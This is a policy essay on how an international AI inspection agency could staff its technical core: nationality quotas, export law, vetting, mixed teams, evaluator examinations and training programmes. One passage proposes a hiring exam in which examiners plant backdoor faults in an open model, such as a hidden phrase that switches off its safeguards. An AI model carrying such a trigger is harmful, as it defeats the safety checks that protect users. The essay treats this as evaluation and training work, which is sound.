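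If the United States and China adopted the Argentine-Brazilian model for AI, Chinese inspectors would visit American laboratories and American inspectors would visit Chinese ones. Neither government would have to trust an international civil servant from a country with little frontier experience. But Argentina and Brazil had already begun to reconcile, and neither led the world in nuclear technology, whereas an American AI laboratory would be showing its work to nationals of its strongest competitor.

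Nuclear inspectors can also do much of their job without learning how a machine works, because they measure the material that goes in and comes out. Brazil used this argument to keep its centrifuges at Resende behind panels, and in 2004 the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the plant without a full view of the centrifuges. An AI inspector can count chips and measure electricity without seeing any code, but she may need to see much more to find out what a training run is for.

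### When showing something counts as exporting it

Even if the US government accepted a Chinese inspector, American export law might stop her from looking at a laboratory's screens. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A conversation or a visual inspection can count as a release if it reveals how the technology works. If exporting the technology to the inspector's country would require a licence, the laboratory needs one before showing it to her.

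The regulations define nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and they exempt permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status there. A researcher from Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The separate US rules on military technology are based on every citizenship a person holds or has held, so they treat her as both Chinese and Canadian. An agency that recorded only one nationality for each employee would not know which rules restricted that person's access.

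Restrictions on deemed exports cover only controlled technology, which excludes published research and openly released models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the control list. In May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The deemed export principle remained, and a later government could list model weights again, so a treaty should not depend on what the list contains when states sign.

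US rules already contain an exception for some exports to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspection work. An AI agency would need a similar exception covering individual inspectors of every nationality. Without it, laboratories would have to apply for a licence for each inspector, and the Commerce Department could decide who inspected American companies by answering some applications more slowly than others.

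China's rules on technology exports cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, and its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI methods since 2020. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, anyone in China needs official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body. It is not obvious whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body, and the treaty would have to settle this.

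China can also restrict the experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. For the same reason, the government may not let them take a five-year post abroad. The agency could then fill China's share of posts only with people Beijing was willing to release, or with Chinese citizens already living abroad, whom Beijing might not regard as its own.

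### Vetting by the agency or by the home state

An international agency has no police or intelligence files of its own, so the easiest way to check staff is to have their home governments do it. But home-state vetting mainly protects the home state. The American board asked whether staff were loyal to the United States. According to the Senate committee, the KGB did the background checks on Soviet candidates, so an intelligence officer would have passed easily. Home-state vetting also gives each government a veto over which of its citizens can work for the agency, which it could use against political opponents.

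The agency could do its own checks on employment, income, debts and conflicts of interest, asking everyone the same questions. This treats staff more equally, but candidates from countries with poor records may look suspicious only because their information is harder to verify. A state could also send the agency false information about a rival's candidates. Letting candidates see and answer the allegations would help, but governments often refuse to reveal their sources.

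A check for something rare tends to flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and ten of them secretly work for a government. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag about 58 people, about 50 of them honest. A flag may therefore justify a second interview but not rejection.

### Access by task

Most staff need only some of the secrets to do their work. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities needs to ask it questions, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, but seldom needs a copy of the weights. Someone checking a limit on training needs chip counts, power use and job records, but not the training data. Someone planning inspections doesn't need to see test results.

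This remedy does little harm to equal treatment if the same limits apply to everyone who does a given task. But managers could still discriminate when they assign the tasks. If they quietly keep Chinese staff off the tests with safeguards removed, the agency has an unpublished nationality rule that nobody can appeal against. Auditors could look for such a pattern if the agency recorded who asked for access, who received it and who denied it. Developers and governments could also abuse the limits by declaring so much material sensitive that nobody could do a proper test.

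An agency that granted access by task could give all its members the results of a test while letting only a few people handle the model. This would partly address both the American concern of February 2026 about authoritarian influence and the Finnish and Norwegian call that September for trusted evaluation in every region. Members would still have to trust the few people with access to the model, so the nationalities of those people would matter more than the overall staffing figures.

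### Mixed teams

Putting several nationalities on a team protects its findings better than its secrets. Suppose that one employee in a hundred would falsify a result for a government. If two independent people must sign the report, the chance that both would falsify it is one in 10,000. Two people who answer to the same government are not independent, so the second signature should come from another country. But if one employee in a hundred would leak, a team of five has almost a 5 per cent chance of including a leaker, against 1 per cent for a single inspector. Large mixed teams are therefore better suited to work where the main danger is a dishonest report, and small teams to work that gives access to model weights.

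Requiring teams to mix nationalities treats staff unequally, because managers choose members by nationality. An American may get a place because the team needs an American, while a better-qualified Brazilian stays at headquarters. A state could also stop an inspection by refusing one member of a required mix, or block the report by telling its own national not to sign it. Letting members record a disagreement in the report, instead of requiring everyone's consent, would remove much of that power.

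### Keeping staff away from their own country

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, bars nationals of the inspected state and of the state that requested the inspection from the inspection team. The same rule for AI would exclude a large share of experts from many inspections, because most of the sites and most of the experts are in the same two countries. The table uses the technical core of 100 from the earlier calculation by workplace, with 34 Americans, 41 Chinese and 25 others.

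| Rule | Could inspect US laboratories | Could inspect Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody inspects their own country | 66 | 59 |
| The US refuses Chinese staff and China refuses Americans | 59 | 66 |
| Both of these restrictions | 25 | 25 |
| Only the rival's nationals inspect, as in ABACC | 41 | 34 |

With both restrictions, none of the 75 Americans and Chinese could inspect in either country, so the other 25 people would have to do all the work in both. If staff were counted by first degree, there would be 30 such people. This gives an agency a practical reason, apart from fairness, to recruit technical staff from other countries, since they may be the only inspectors both powers will admit. Fifty more American experts would not help if the agency lacked people who could enter a Chinese data centre. However, Iran's case shows that a government can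 turn against third countries too, and a refusal of five or six of the 25 could leave the inspectorate without a particular skill.

The restrictions would also limit careers, because inspectors become senior by inspecting the most advanced laboratories, and most Americans and Chinese would never get the chance. A state could also exploit the rule by still claiming an emigrant as its national, which would let it disqualify her from inspecting its companies even if she had left thirty years before and had no wish to go back. The agency should therefore decide for itself which nationality counts.

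### Inspection at the developer's site

The agency could leave the weights at the developer's laboratory and send its testers there. They would work on the developer's machines, and the developer would check that they took away only agreed results. The agency would then have no collection of rival companies' models for anyone to steal.

This makes the agency depend on the host. A developer could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it sells, so inspectors would need to compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the system in use. The host government could also keep people out without formally refusing them. Iran denied visas to IAEA officials and removed inspectors, according to a joint statement published by the UK government. Staff whose passports make visas slow to get would miss inspections even though the agency had not decided to exclude them.

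On-site work does not remove the export problem either, because US law treats showing controlled source code to a foreign inspector in California as an export (a "deemed export"). Working on site helps most when inspectors only need to query a model or measure a cluster. For deeper inspections, the treaty would have to give inspectors the right to enter and to see specified material, and require each host to issue visas and export permissions within a fixed time. A host that missed the deadline would breach the treaty, and the agency would not have to prove that the host had acted because of an inspector's nationality.

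## Choosing a staffing design and checking that it works

If an agency wants inspectors that both the United States and China will admit, it must recruit many of them from other countries. The table compares six staffing designs for the hypothetical agency with 300 geographical posts, 100 of them in the technical core.

| Design | How it works | Who gains | How it fails | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
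| UN ranges for all posts | Membership, budget share and population give each state a band of posts | The largest contributors, above all the US and China | Totals balance while two nationalities fill the core | The core and the other posts have very different mixes of nationalities |
| UN ranges with the core exempt | Open competition for the core, ranges for the other 200 posts | Countries with many experts | Managers classify ordinary posts as core | The core grows faster than its workload |
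| Regional floors | Each region has a minimum number of posts | Regions with few staff, especially their larger countries | A few countries take the region's posts, or posts stay empty | A region meets its floor but no new country has staff |
| Cap on any one nationality | No country's nationals may exceed a set share | Countries with some experts, but fewer than the leaders | The agency hires the people it needs as consultants | Consultants' nationalities differ sharply from those of staff |
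| Dated targets with funded training | The agency commits to a mix by a certain year and pays to train candidates | Countries with good engineers but no frontier laboratory | The money runs out, or trainees leave for companies | Few trainees take the entrance examination |
| Smaller agency of willing states | Only the states that join share the posts | The founders | Other states reject its findings | Non-members refuse its inspectors or set up a rival |

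UN ranges would be the easiest to negotiate, because governments already know the formula and it reserves no posts. But the formula counts a head of model testing and a junior budget officer equally. Even informal balancing can slow recruitment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reports that pressure to balance hires across member states made it harder for the European Commission's AI Office to fill vacancies, including leadership roles. The office had 125 staff in late 2025 and a goal of 140. Slow procedures and administrative requirements also hampered hiring, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to national balancing.

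Regional floors are hard quotas, and their effect depends on which posts they cover. The agency could meet a floor for the whole staff by hiring Africans and Latin Americans only as trainers and administrators. If each of the UN's five regional groups instead had a floor of five posts in the core, the Western and Asia-Pacific groups would fill theirs even without the rule, so it would affect at most 15 posts. If two open competitions produced no qualified candidate from a region, the agency could fill the post with someone from any region for three years and publish that it had done so.

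A cap doesn't depend on counts of AI talent, so it works even if those counts are wrong. But it has to include consultants. The IAEA had about one consultant for every four regular professionals in June 2025, and an agency with a similar ratio could get around a cap on regular staff alone by hiring consultants.

Technical managers will like targets because they exclude no candidate today. But targets are easy to miss, as the UN's pledge on geographical vacancies showed. A target would be more credible if the treaty set aside money for training and automatically lowered a cap on the target date.

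The UN formula works better with fewer members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders for a project to build advanced AI: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If they shared 300 posts under the UN's weights, the United States would have a midpoint of about 97 and New Zealand about 14, so even the smallest member would have a usable range. The paper concedes that such a group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

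### Why the UN exempts language posts

The UN recruits its translators and interpreters through open examinations and does not count their posts towards any country's range. The United Nations assessment of 2018 lists both quality and increased diversity as aims of these examinations.

Several features of translation work make its exemption from geographic quotas acceptable to governments. An examiner can mark a translation without knowing who wrote it. The UN's six official languages spread the posts over several parts of the world. Within one language, most candidates may come from a few countries, but nobody expects Russian translators, for example, to come equally from all 193 member states. Translators also have little power over governments, since a delegate who dislikes a translation can ask for a correction.

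Examiners can mark much of the work in AI evaluation anonymously, as they can in translation. But the strongest evaluators would come mainly from two rival countries, and their findings could keep a company's product off the market, so governments would have more reason to object to an exemption for evaluators than to the one for translators.

### An examination for AI evaluators

A practical examination could still do part of what the language examinations do. The examiners could take an openly available model and plant faults in it, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its safeguards. Each candidate would get the same computer, the same AI tools and two days to find the faults. The score would be the number of faults found, minus a penalty for false alarms.

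Such a test would have to be long to rank candidates reliably. If there are *k* planted faults and a candidate has a probability *p* of finding each one, independently of the others, the standard error of her score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*)

Suppose one candidate finds 60 per cent of such faults on average and another finds 75 per cent. With 20 faults, the weaker candidate would match or beat the stronger one about one time in five. With 80 faults, this would happen only about one time in forty.

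The agency could therefore use geography fairly by treating candidates whose scores are too close to separate as equal, and choosing among them someone from a country with few staff in the core. The expected loss of skill would be small, since the scores give little reason to prefer one of these candidates to another. Nationality would not help a candidate who scored well below the others.

An AI examination would also go out of date much faster than a language one, because a tester who passed on one generation of models may not understand the next, while a good translator is still good five years later. The agency would need to update the examination at least once a year and hire successful candidates soon after they pass.

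Letting anyone enter the examination does not guarantee equal access to it. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that many AI courses at the leading universities are in English. To reduce these barriers, the agency could run examination centres in every region, supply the computing power and offer the questions in several languages. It would still need a separate test of whether candidates can keep secrets and stay polite when a laboratory's lawyer refuses them access, because finding planted faults does not measure those skills.

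### Dividing the 300 posts

If the agency filled its 100 core posts in proportion to where conference authors work, Americans and Chinese would take 75 of them. That is about the two countries' combined midpoint under the UN formula, so the core posts alone would use it up before the agency hired any lawyers or trainers.

An agency that kept to the midpoints would fill almost all the other 200 posts, for work such as writing training manuals and running the payroll, with people from the other 191 countries. It could truthfully state in its annual report that Americans and Chinese held a quarter of its posts, as the formula intended, even though they held three quarters of the posts that involve testing models and inspecting data centres.

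Exempting the core from the ranges would make this worse. The formula would apply to a base of 200 posts and give the two countries another 49, on top of their 75 in the core. They would then have about 124 posts, or 41 per cent of the agency. Governments that accepted the exemption as a minor technical matter might be surprised by the total.

The last row of the table keeps the core within the ranges and limits Americans and Chinese together to 40 per cent of it.

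| Rule | US and Chinese staff in core | Others in core | US and Chinese staff in other posts | Others in other posts | US and Chinese share of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN ranges for all posts | 75 | 25 | about 0 | 200 | 25% |
| Core exempt | 75 | 25 | 49 | 151 | 41% |
| UN ranges with a 40 per cent cap in the core | 40 | 60 | 34 | 166 | 25% |

The cap leaves the two countries' total almost unchanged, but it moves 35 core posts to other nationals and raises the number of inspectors from neither country from 25 to 60. If each country refused the other's nationals and nobody could inspect their own country, only those 60 could work in both. For that reason alone, the cap may be worth some loss of skill.

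The skill the agency would lose depends on how many people qualify. Suppose that 1,000 people pass the examination, 750 of them American or Chinese, and that skill follows the same bell curve in both groups. The best 100 overall would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Under the cap, the agency would take the best 40 of the 750, who average 2.04, and the best 60 of the other 250, who average 1.30. The average for the core would fall to 1.59, a loss of about 0.16 standard deviations. The least skilled person hired would be at 0.7 instead of 1.3, so managers would need to choose carefully which jobs to give the lowest-ranked hires.

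With a smaller pool, the cap could leave posts empty. If only 200 people passed and a quarter were from other countries, there would be 50 candidates for 60 posts. At that ratio, the agency needs at least 240 qualified people to fill all 60 posts, and many more to be selective.

The cap does not determine which countries benefit. Most of the 35 posts would probably go to Europeans, Canadians, South Koreans and other nationals of rich countries with strong laboratories or universities. The agency could address this with a separate target for developing countries other than China, for example 20 core posts within ten years.

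### How quickly the mix could change

An agency that began with 75 Americans and Chinese in the core could not bring the number down to 40 at once without dismissing good staff. Let *s* be the share of vacancies that go to other nationals and *q* the proportion of posts that fall vacant each year. If people of all nationalities leave at the same rate, the number of other nationals in the core after *t* years is

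*N*(*t*) = 100*s* − (100*s* − 25) e^(−*qt*)

The IAEA lost 249 people in two years from a regular professional staff of about 1,160, so *q* is roughly 0.11. At that rate, it would take about six years to reach 60 other nationals if every vacancy went to them, eleven years if three quarters did, and seventeen if two thirds did. If only half did, the number would level off at 50 and never reach 60.

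Growing into the cap would be easier. An agency could open with 53 core posts, about 40 of them held by Americans and Chinese, and give the next 47 to other nationals. It would then meet the cap when it reached 100 posts, without anyone leaving. It might have time to do this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding, and treats data-centre inspections as a similarly distant goal. But a crisis could force an AI agency to start inspecting much sooner, and it would then have to hire whoever was available.

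### Programmes that enlarge the pool

Either way, the agency needs about eight new core staff a year from outside the United States and China. It could train some of them itself. The table shows how much that might cost, assuming annual costs of $150,000 for a junior officer (including supervision), $40,000 for a fellowship, and $3 million for a regional office with ten staff and some computing power.

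| Programme | People starting each year | Length | Yearly cost once running | Time until trainees can do core work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young professionals examination | 7 | 3 years | $3.2 million | 2–3 years |
| Sponsored junior officers | 10 | 2 years | $3.0 million | 2–3 years |
| Master's fellowships | 30 | 2 years | $2.4 million | 4–5 years |
| One regional office with visiting researchers | 10 | 1 year | $3.0 million | 1–3 years |

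Together these programmes would train 57 people a year for $11.6 million. If one in seven later joined the core, the programmes would supply the eight recruits. If the agency spent $200,000 on each of its 300 posts, its payroll would be $60 million, and training would add almost a fifth to that. This is expensive, but training the others would still be useful if they went to work for national testing institutes.

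Young professionals examinations are the UN's usual entry route for graduates from countries with too few staff. People recruited this way always count towards their country's range, even if they move to a post that would not otherwise count. But the route into junior jobs is slow. According to the United Nations staffing report for 2024, the average outside recruit to a junior post such as P-2 was 34.7 years old. The UN attributes this to long waits on lists of approved candidates and to managers who prefer experience even for junior work. An AI agency would also need enough junior posts. Only 78 of the IAEA's 1,136 regular professionals were in the two lowest grades in June 2025. At that proportion, a core of 100 professionals would include seven junior posts, a third of what the programme in the table needs.

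Junior officers mostly come from countries that can pay for them. Sixteen IAEA members, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, have arrangements to sponsor junior officers, and they funded 57 in two years. None of the sixteen is in Africa, Latin America, or South or Southeast Asia. An AI agency could require each sponsor to pay for one officer from a developing country for every one of its own nationals it sponsors. Some sponsors would probably then send fewer people, so a common fund financed from the regular budget would be more reliable.

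The IAEA's recruitment missions have the same weakness, because they have mostly reached countries that could already afford to help their own candidates. In two years the agency held missions, in person or online, for 15 countries, and all but Singapore were in Europe, North America or East Asia. It accepted every request it received, but it generally carries out missions only when a member state invites it and pays, or alongside one of its own meetings. An AI agency could pay for a dozen trips a year itself, which would cost very little compared with training.

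Internships have changed more. The share of IAEA interns from developing countries rose from 48.2 to 57.9 per cent between the last two reporting periods. An internship is too short to train a tester, but it can show a student what the work involves and help the agency spot good candidates.

Fellowships reach more people for the money but take the longest. Their main risk is that graduates stay abroad, as most Indian-educated researchers in the conference data did. A fellowship that included two years of computing time at a university in the student's own country would give her a reason to return and a resource to work with there. Since 1983 the IAEA has trained small groups of young graduates from developing countries in nuclear safeguards, and some have become inspectors. A course like this is closer to what an AI agency needs than a general degree is.

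Regional offices could produce results soonest, because they can hire engineers who already work nearby. They would also give their host countries an advantage, as the UN's large office in Nairobi seems to have done for Kenya. Three small offices in different regions would spread that advantage better than a single large office, though each would need its own secure equipment.

All these programmes work better if candidates know which jobs will open. The IAEA gives its members a two-year forecast of vacancies, with the requirements for each post. It expects 78 regular professionals to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 of them in the department that carries out inspections. With a similar forecast, an AI agency could start training a replacement for a data-centre inspector before that inspector left.

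### If the United States or China stays out

If a country stayed out of the agency, its nationals could still work there unless the treaty barred them. Neither Article 101 of the UN Charter nor Article VII.D of the IAEA Statute limits recruitment to nationals of member states, and Swiss citizens worked for the UN long before Switzerland joined in 2002. The European Union normally requires its officials to be citizens of a member state, but after Brexit the Commission let most of its British permanent officials keep their jobs, although it could have dismissed them. An AI treaty should specify whether the agency may hire nationals of non-member states and what happens to staff whose country leaves.

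A non-member government could still stop its citizens from joining, since it would not have promised to respect the staff's independence as UN members do under Article 100. Forethought suggests that other countries could pressure Washington by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, and a government outside an AI agency could threaten the agency in the same way. Recruits from a non-member country would also bring skill but no access to that country's laboratories, which the agency would have no right to enter.

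If only one of the United States and China joined, the formula would give that country more posts. China would gain about ten if the United States stayed out. If China stayed out and the other members divided its budget share in proportion to their own, the American midpoint would rise from 38 to about 47. Keeping the UN's 22 per cent ceiling on contributions would hold the American midpoint at about 38, and members other than the United States would have to pay the difference.

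Hiring nationals of non-members leaves fewer posts for members, whose midpoints add up to the full 300. If the agency hired 34 Americans while the United States was not a member, 266 posts would remain, and members would end up on average 11 per cent below their midpoints. The agency could avoid this by subtracting posts held by non-members' nationals from the base figure each year.

The pool would also become more lopsided. Without Americans, Chinese researchers would make up 62 per cent of the remaining conference authors by workplace and 66 per cent by first degree. Without Chinese researchers, the American share would be 58 per cent by workplace but only 30 per cent by first degree. A joint cap of 40 posts would then fail, because the one power that joined could take all 40. Separate caps of 20 for each country would set the same combined limit when both are members, and would still hold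 the remaining country to 20 if one left. American appointments would also no longer reduce the number of posts open to China.

### Staffing in the published proposals

Treaty drafts for an AI agency describe its governing bodies in much more detail than its staff. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the head of a technical body with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. The treaty article that creates this body has no rules on how staff are recruited or on their nationality.

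Other articles come closer to a staffing rule. Training runs above the lower threshold would need written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", who would have to be physically present. A Brazilian company planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would therefore need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, but not from a Brazilian one. The United States and China would also provide auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. The inspectors and auditors would act for their governments, which Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to do. That may reassure the two powers, but it gives other countries little reason to regard the inspectors as neutral. Every member state would have a representative only in the research division.

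In the same draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, after finding 2,708 names in the contributor lists of six developers. A core of 100 would need only 2 per cent of them. But they also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. If the core had to come from that group, it would need at least two thirds of them. Testing a model is probably less demanding than building one, so the pool of suitable people should be larger than Luan's figure, though nobody has measured it.

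*Article III*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that members fill by "equitable geographic representation". The article does not apply this principle to the agency's technical secretariat, which would carry out the inspections that the council approves.

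Forethought's plan specifies how founders would share votes, data centres and pieces of the encrypted model. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the development work under contract. Most of the technical staff would presumably be company employees, so a rule for the organisation's own posts would not affect them.

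Earlier proposals left more undecided. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) called for later negotiations to set up the enforcing agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists that idea alongside PauseAI's proposed safety agency and Tolga Bilge's proposed commission.

There are good reasons for such gaps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which presents the book's treaty, says that its drafters are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argued that there was no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI, and the Finnish and Norwegian call came only a year later. But leaving staffing until after a treaty is signed would let the first director settle it through the first hundred appointments.

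A short, workable clause could make technical competence the paramount consideration, require an open examination for core posts, and limit each nationality's share of those posts. The numbers could go in an annex, which members can usually change more easily than the treaty. The clause should also specify how the agency counts dual nationals and require a review every five years.

### What to publish each year

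Member states can check a staffing rule only if the agency publishes figures that separate the core from the other posts. Existing organisations provide some models. The UN gives its members a staffing portal with daily updates, and its report for 2024 was the first to show how candidates from different groups of countries fared at each stage of selection. The IAEA lists consultants by nationality. An AI agency could publish the following each year, grouping countries where a figure would identify one person:

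- **Staff by nationality, grade and function**, with consultants and people on loan from governments or companies included and the core shown separately.
- **Applicants, examination passes and appointments** by group of countries, so that members can see whether a shortage starts with too few applications or later in the process.
- **Vacant core posts**, with the time each has been empty and whether a cap or floor prevented an appointment.
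- **Inspectors available for each major AI state**, by specialism, after refusals and visa delays.
- **Senior posts that passed to a successor of the same nationality**, with the number of times in a row.
- **Trainees by nationality and sponsor**, with the cost per person and where they work five years later.
- **The share of deliberately planted faults that testing teams found**, compared with earlier years. If this falls after a change in the staffing rule, the agency should check whether the tests became harder before it blames the rule.
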